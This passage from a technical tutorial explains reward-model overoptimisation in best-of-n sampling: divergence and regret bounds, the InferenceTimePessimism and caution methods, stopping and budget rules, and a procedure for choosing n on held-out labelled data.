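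One way to check for heavy tails is to score about 10,000 reference responses and plot the logarithm of the share above each score. A roughly straight line, or one that gets steeper, suggests an exponential or lighter tail, and a line that flattens suggests a heavy one. The plot can't show how the tail behaves for responses rarer than about 1 in 10,000, or whether the high scores are errors. To check for errors, people can compare current responses with those from an earlier checkpoint every few hundred training steps, without knowing which is which. If the learned reward predicts that the current responses will win 80% of comparisons but people prefer them only half the time, the remedy is to return to the earlier checkpoint and add the new comparisons to the reward model's training data before continuing.

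## Choosing and limiting n in best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection can cause overoptimisation without any training, because a larger n favours high scores more strongly. As the first section showed, best-of-n needs no normaliser and depends only on how the scores rank responses to the same prompt, so only ranking errors can make it pick a worse response.

Reward model errors matter most among the highest-scoring responses, because best-of-n favours them. If ties and repeated responses are rare, best-of-n returns a response at score quantile u about n·u^(n−1) times as often as the reference policy generates it. At n = 100, half of the returned responses come from the top 0.7% of the reference policy's output by score.

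Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to the worst 0.1% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. It orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. The table shows how often best-of-n beats a random reference response, judged first by the reward model and then by true quality.

| n | Chance of returning an overrated response | Win rate by learned score | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
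| 10 | 1.0% | 91% | 90% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 97% | 94% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.9% | 37% |

The best n is about 30, and nothing in the learned scores reveals this.

### Distance from the reference policy

Many papers give the KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy as log n − (n−1)/n. The formula follows from the factor n·u^(n−1), whose logarithm is log n + (n−1)·log u. The average of log u over returned responses is −1/n.

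This calculation treats quantiles as continuous, but a language model can write the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, assuming that the number of possible responses is finite and each has a different reward. With two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. For the four responses A to D from the first section, the bound at n = 4 is 0.64 and the true value is 0.57. At n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9, but the true value is only 3.0, because best-of-n can at most return D every time.

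The formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the chance that two random responses to the prompt are identical. If that chance is one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.02 at n = 100, so it is accurate for most long, open-ended text. For short answers, it can be far too high. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator based on the reference probability of the returned response. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that its average is also an upper bound.

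A small KL divergence doesn't make a large n safe. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds several other divergences, which implies that the χ² divergence of best-of-n is at most n²/(2n−1) − 1, or roughly n/2.

| n | KL bound | χ² bound | Largest possible rise in average error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
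| 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 22 |

The last column is the square root of χ², which limits how far selection can raise the reward model's average error (see the previous section). Going from n = 100 to n = 1,000 adds 2.3 to the KL bound but roughly triples this limit.

### Coverage, reward error and the regret bound

The best-known overoptimisation curves are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As selection got stronger, the learned score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), using 512 stored responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. For three language models, the average score of the selected response rose with n, while accuracy peaked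 and then fell.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the shape of these curves with two quantities, both defined for a single prompt.

- **Coverage, C,** measures how well the reference policy covers the responses we want. For a good comparison policy π*, it is the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from π*. If π* writes only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference policy, C is one divided by the success rate. A coverage of 10 then means that the reference policy succeeds 10% of the time. (A lower number means better coverage.)
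- **The mean squared reward error, ε²,** is the average of (learned reward − true reward)² over reference responses.

The regret is how far best-of-n's average true reward falls short of π*'s. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and n is large enough relative to the coverage, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max·C·log(R_max/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first part falls as 1/n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as one from π*. The second part rises with n. The returned response is one of the n drawn, so its squared error can't exceed the sum of all n squared errors, which is n·ε² on average.

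Take C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1. The logarithm is 4.6, so the two parts are 46/n and 0.01·√n.

| n | Falling part | Rising part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 276 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two parts are equal near n = 276. Their sum is slightly lower at about n = 440, but the curve is flat there. At n = 10,000 the rising part reaches 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing.

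These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the trade-off behaves, but n = 276 isn't a recommendation for any real system. The bound also describes the worst case that C and ε allow. A reward model can do much better than this if its errors are spread evenly instead of concentrated in its highest scores.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the rising part is unavoidable for best-of-n. For any n, they construct a case in which best-of-n loses about √(n·ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with the best n, its guaranteed regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the best achievable rate is ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce best-of-n's guaranteed regret by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 at the best achievable rate.

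If π* never makes a response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does, the first part of the bound becomes R_max·exp(−n/C), which falls much faster as n grows. In the example, n = 46 then brings the sum down to about 0.08. Pass-or-fail tasks meet this condition when π* chooses among correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, so best-of-n is close to optimal for them when n is well chosen.

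### An alternative with its own normalising constant

In best-of-n, a single number sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two with InferenceTimePessimism, which aims to sample from

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β).

This policy maximises average reward minus β/2 times its χ² divergence from the reference. It never returns a response that scores below λ, and above λ a response's probability rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. Like Z in the tilted policy, the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

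The algorithm needs only samples and scores:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r_i − λ)/β) over the n responses is 1.
3. Set M = (R_max − λ)/β. Go through a set of n responses and accept each with probability max(0, (r_i − λ)/β)/M.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one extra draw from the reference policy.

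In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same n responses for steps 1 and 3, and fell back on best-of-n when step 3 accepted none of them.

Suppose the five scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with β = 0.1 and R_max = 1. If all five counted, λ would be their mean minus β, or 0.44. But 0.2 and 0.4 are below 0.44, so they can't count. In general, if the top j of n responses count, λ is (their sum/n − β)/(j/n). We drop the lowest score and recompute λ until it lies between the last dropped score and the lowest remaining one. This gives 0.50, then 0.53, then 0.55, when only 0.7 and 0.9 are left. Their weights are 1.5 and 3.5, which add up to 5, so the average over all five responses is the required 1.

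M is 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, so the algorithm accepts the response scoring 0.7 with probability 0.33 and the one scoring 0.9 with probability 0.78. If it goes through these five responses in random order, it returns the top one 65% of the time, the second 20% of the time, and neither 15% of the time. Best-of-5 would always return the top one. At β = 0.04 or below, only the top response has weight, while at β = 0.5 even the response scoring 0.2 has some.

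#### Why a rough constant is enough

Rejection sampling only needs the weights to be in the right proportion, because accepting and rejecting normalises them. Suppose we had estimated λ as 0.50 instead of 0.55. The amount by which scores exceed λ, averaged over all five responses, would be 0.12 instead of 0.10, and the sampler would follow exactly the policy for β = 0.12. An error in λ therefore changes the strength of the penalty only slightly.

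The constant λ is also much easier to estimate than Z. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no term in the average used to estimate λ exceeds about 11, whereas a term in the estimate of Z can reach exp(10), or about 22,000. Huang and colleagues show that a sample size of order R_max/β, times a logarithmic factor, is enough for both estimating λ and the rejection step. Rejection sampling from the tilted policy can need exp(R_max/β) draws.

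#### Why more samples do no harm

The target policy depends on β but not on n. Drawing more responses improves the estimate of λ and makes step 3 more likely to accept something, but it doesn't strengthen the selection. At β = 0.1 with rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about 11 times as likely as under the reference policy, whereas best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely. An overrated response that appears once in 1,000 draws would therefore be returned at most about 1% of the time, even with a million samples.

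With the best β, the regret bound is proportional to √(C·ε²), the best rate any method can guarantee. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, that β is 0.003, and the bound is the sum of three terms of about 0.03 each, compared with 0.33 for best-of-n. This comparison is rough because the constants are unknown. Accuracy can still fall as n grows if a smaller n did better than the guarantee, but not below the guarantee.

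The best β depends on C and ε, which nobody knows in advance, so it has to be tuned. Calibration also matters more here than in best-of-n. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores shifts λ by the same amount and cancels, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. Using a single β for all prompts therefore only makes sense if a 0.1-point lead means roughly the same thing for each prompt.

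#### Results

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses to each problem in GSM8K, in the harder mathematics set MATH, and in a set of college questions from MMLU. They simulated each method by repeatedly drawing subsets of these responses. The table compares best-of-8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy from a single response. OASST is a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ARMO-RM is the largest of the four tested.

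| Language model and benchmark | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | OASST | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | OASST | −4.9% | −1.9% |
| Llama-3-3B, MMLU | OASST | +16.8% | +16.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | ARMO-RM | +102.1% | +91.4% |

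InferenceTimePessimism mostly prevents the loss with the weak reward model but gains little, and best-of-n outperforms it on both Mistral benchmarks with the strong one. On one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues plotted, ARMO-RM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one, so best-of-n with a large enough n would always select a correct answer, and pessimism could only hinder that.

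The comparison also gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because β was tuned and n was not. Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well, as their theory predicts for pass-or-fail tasks. The methods should differ more on open-ended tasks, but the test on 128 questions from AlpacaEval 2.0 was too noisy to show a difference. The practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that a poorly chosen n reduces its performance less than it reduces that of best-of-n.

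### Does squared error measure the right thing?

The regret bound uses the squared error of the scores, although best-of-n uses only their order. Multiplying a perfect reward model's scores by 10 would give it a large ε² without changing any of its choices. Sriraman and Block (2026) raise this objection in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They instead measure error as the share of pairs of reference responses that the reward model puts in the wrong order, counting a pair as half an error if only the true reward or only the reward model ties it. They also replace regret with the true win rate against the reference policy, which they aim to make high.

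Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and that the χ² method of Huang and colleagues can be arbitrarily worse. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, because a low pairwise error doesn't guarantee a high average reward. If a few responses are disastrous and the rest are nearly equal, the average reward matters more than the win rate. For a chat assistant that people judge by comparing responses, the win rate is the more natural goal.

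In both analyses, a large n is dangerous. The reward model in the first table has a pairwise error of only 0.2%, yet best-of-1,000 loses most of its comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises a policy for giving responses more than M times their reference probability. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

InferenceTimePessimism treats all responses with the same score alike, whether or not the reward model has any basis for scoring them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of responses that look unfamiliar. The method, called caution, works as follows:

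1. Generate ordinary responses with the language model and run them through the reward model, recording its internal representation of each at some layer.
2. Train a small second network to predict that representation from the text.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared prediction error, which tends to be large for text unlike the training responses.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward score and return the candidate with the highest result.

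The training needs prompts but no human judgements, and scoring a candidate takes roughly twice the computation. Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, and trained the second network only on GSM8K prompts. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
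| Reward only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduces the decline. But ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar-looking response did better than selecting by reward on all three benchmarks. It was the best method on two of them, where this reward model's scores made selection worse. The experiment shows that typical answers are a good choice when the reward model is weak, but it doesn't show how much caution helps when the reward model is strong. Caution could also reject excellent responses because they are unusual.

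Accuracy depends on the weight given to the penalty. On GSM8K at n = 512, it rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 72.5% at a weight of 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. Predicting the output of a random network, a standard way to detect unfamiliar inputs, reached only 74.9% at best, so the information in the reward model's own representation seems to be important.

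### A solvable model of an imperfect judge

Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a case simple enough to solve with formulas. A regression model gives normally distributed numerical answers to a question, and a judge gives higher rewards to answers closer to its own estimate of the truth. The selection rule picks one of n answers with probability proportional to exp(reward/T). As the temperature T approaches zero, this becomes best-of-n.

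Suppose the true answer is 1, the model's answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge prefers answers closer to 2. A single answer has an average squared error of 2. With best-of-4 this falls to 0.46, because selection pulls the answers up towards the truth. It rises to 0.61 with best-of-16 and approaches 1 as n grows, because the selected answer gets closer to 2. At a moderate n, the judge's error partly cancels the model's average error, which is the same size but in the opposite direction.

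If the judge is exactly right, the error falls as 1/n², so doubling the number of samples cuts it to a quarter. If the judge is far enough off, a finite n is best, and for a given n there can also be a best temperature. Always choosing the top-scoring answer follows the judge's mistakes too closely, while a high temperature makes little use of the judge's scores.

Halder and Pehlevan checked these predictions on GSM8K with language models as judges. With a weak judge, there was both a best n and a best temperature, and a more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature. With a strong reward model that checks each step of the solution, the error fell almost steadily as n grew. They describe the agreement as qualitative, since a regression model can't predict the best n for a real system.

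### Decisions that compare prompts

The comparisons so far are between responses to the same prompt, so prompt offsets have no effect. Offsets matter when the system has to decide how many samples to draw for a prompt, or whether to answer it at all.

#### When to stop sampling

The simplest stopping rule is to return the first response whose score passes a threshold. With the earlier tax and limerick scores, three of the four tax answers would pass a threshold of 2.5 but none of the limericks would, so the system would keep sampling limericks until it reached its sampling limit.

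A verifier that estimates the probability of a correct answer gives scores that are easier to compare across prompts. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a rule that stops sampling when such a verifier's score reaches a threshold. It compares this with stopping when the most common answer is a set number of votes ahead, and with returning the first solution below a certain length. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the threshold rule needed only about two draws per prompt to beat the voting rule at any budget, and it beat the length rule by 6 to 13 points. On GSM8K, its advantage over voting was significant only at small budgets.

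A more careful rule estimates whether another draw is worth the compute. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) draws a minimum number of responses, exponentiates their rewards and fits an exponential curve to the values above the median. It uses this fit to compute a cautious upper estimate of the score at which further sampling is no longer worth the compute, and stops once the best response exceeds that estimate.

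Without the exponentiation or the margin for uncertainty, the rule works as follows. Suppose the half of a prompt's responses that score above the median exceed it by 0.5 points on average, with an exponential tail. If the best score so far is d points above the median, the expected gain from one more draw is 0.25·exp(−2d). If a draw is worth making only when its expected gain is above 0.01 points, sampling should stop once d reaches 1.6. If the average excess were only 0.05 points, sampling should stop once d reaches about 0.05. Each prompt's offset cancels because the rule fits each prompt separately, but the minimum gain is in points, so the unit of the score still has to be comparable across prompts.

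#### Sharing a budget

A system that answers many prompts at once can give more samples to the prompts that benefit most. In 2024, Damani and colleagues trained an extra model to predict the gain from further samples. *AdaBoN* (2025) divides a fixed budget without training an extra model, so it works with any pair of language model and reward model.

The gain from extra samples depends on the spread of a prompt's scores. For normally distributed scores, going from 8 to 16 samples raises the expected best score by 0.34 standard deviations. That is 0.62 points for the tax question and 0.08 for the limerick, so a rule that maximises total reward would give most of the samples to the tax question. This is right if the tax answers differ more in quality, but wasteful if the reward model compresses its scores for limericks. Checking the preference probabilities separately for each kind of prompt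 helps show whether a 1-point gap means the same thing on both. Replacing scores with quantiles wouldn't help, because the best of n has an average quantile of about n/(n+1) on every prompt, so the samples would always be split evenly.

#### Declining to answer

A rule for declining to answer has the same problem as a stopping threshold, and it is also affected by selection, because picking the highest score favours errors that raise the score. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and reward error, which are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 responses then scores 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only 1.25 points above average. A cut-off chosen using single random responses would therefore accept too many poor answers.

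The remedy is to use responses selected by best-of-n, with the same n as the finished system, to fit the conversion from score to the probability that an answer is acceptable. Changing n requires refitting the conversion.

### Choosing n on held-out data

Choosing n requires trusted labels, such as those from a test suite, an answer key or human judgements, because you can't tell from the reward model's scores where true quality peaks. The following procedure works for any reward model.

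1. **Build a pool.** Take several hundred prompts like those the system will face. Draw m responses to each, with the same sampling settings as in use, and score them. A pool about four times the largest n under consideration gives reasonably stable estimates.
2. **Label it.** An automatic checker can label every response. If people have to do it, look at the first 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 responses to each prompt, and label only the top scorer in each group. Each doubling changes the top scorer about half the time, so this takes about four labels per prompt.
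3. **Estimate the true value for each n.** With a fully labelled pool, no new sampling is necessary. If a response ranks i-th from the bottom, it wins in a share C(i−1, n−1)/C(m, n) of all possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Add up these shares for the correct responses and average over prompts.
4. **Compare each n with n = 1.** Compute the difference prompt by prompt, then its average and standard error. Keep only values of n whose improvement is clearly above zero, allowing for the number of values tried. If there are none, use n = 1.
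5. **Choose the smallest n that is close to the best,** and confirm the improvement on fresh prompts.

As an example of step 3, suppose that the responses scoring 0.5 and 0.7 in the earlier set of five are correct and the other three are wrong. The expected accuracy is 40% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2, 40% for n = 3, 20% for n = 4 and zero for n = 5, even though the average score of the selected response rises with each increase in n.

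Step 4 needs more prompts than one might expect. With 500 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the differences, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If six values of n are compared with n = 1 at 95% confidence, an improvement must then be at least about 4.3 points to be statistically significant.

Some developers have only a log with one response per prompt and the user's feedback on it. Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate the value of best-of-n from such data. They draw a pool of fresh, unlabelled responses to each prompt and use the logged response's rank among them to calculate how many times more likely best-of-n would be to return it. This ratio is the response's weight. A response that beats 12 of 15 fresh ones has a weight of 1.93 for n = 4 and 0.98 for n = 8. For n = 16, only a response that beats all 15 has a nonzero weight, which is 16. The estimates for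 large n therefore depend on few prompts and are noisy. To reduce the noise, the method adds a fitted model of the feedback and uses the weights only to correct that model's errors.

They propose two ways to choose n from these estimates. The first picks the n with the highest estimated value. The second picks the n with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over n = 1, or n = 1 if no bound is positive. The second is safer when labels are few, because the highest of many noisy estimates is often highest only by chance.

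The best n can differ greatly between kinds of prompt, so step 3 is worth repeating for each major category. If accuracy peaks at n = 4 on one category and is still rising at n = 64 on another, separate limits will work better than a compromise. The peak also moves whenever the language model, the reward model or the sampling temperature changes, so n should be retested after any of these changes.
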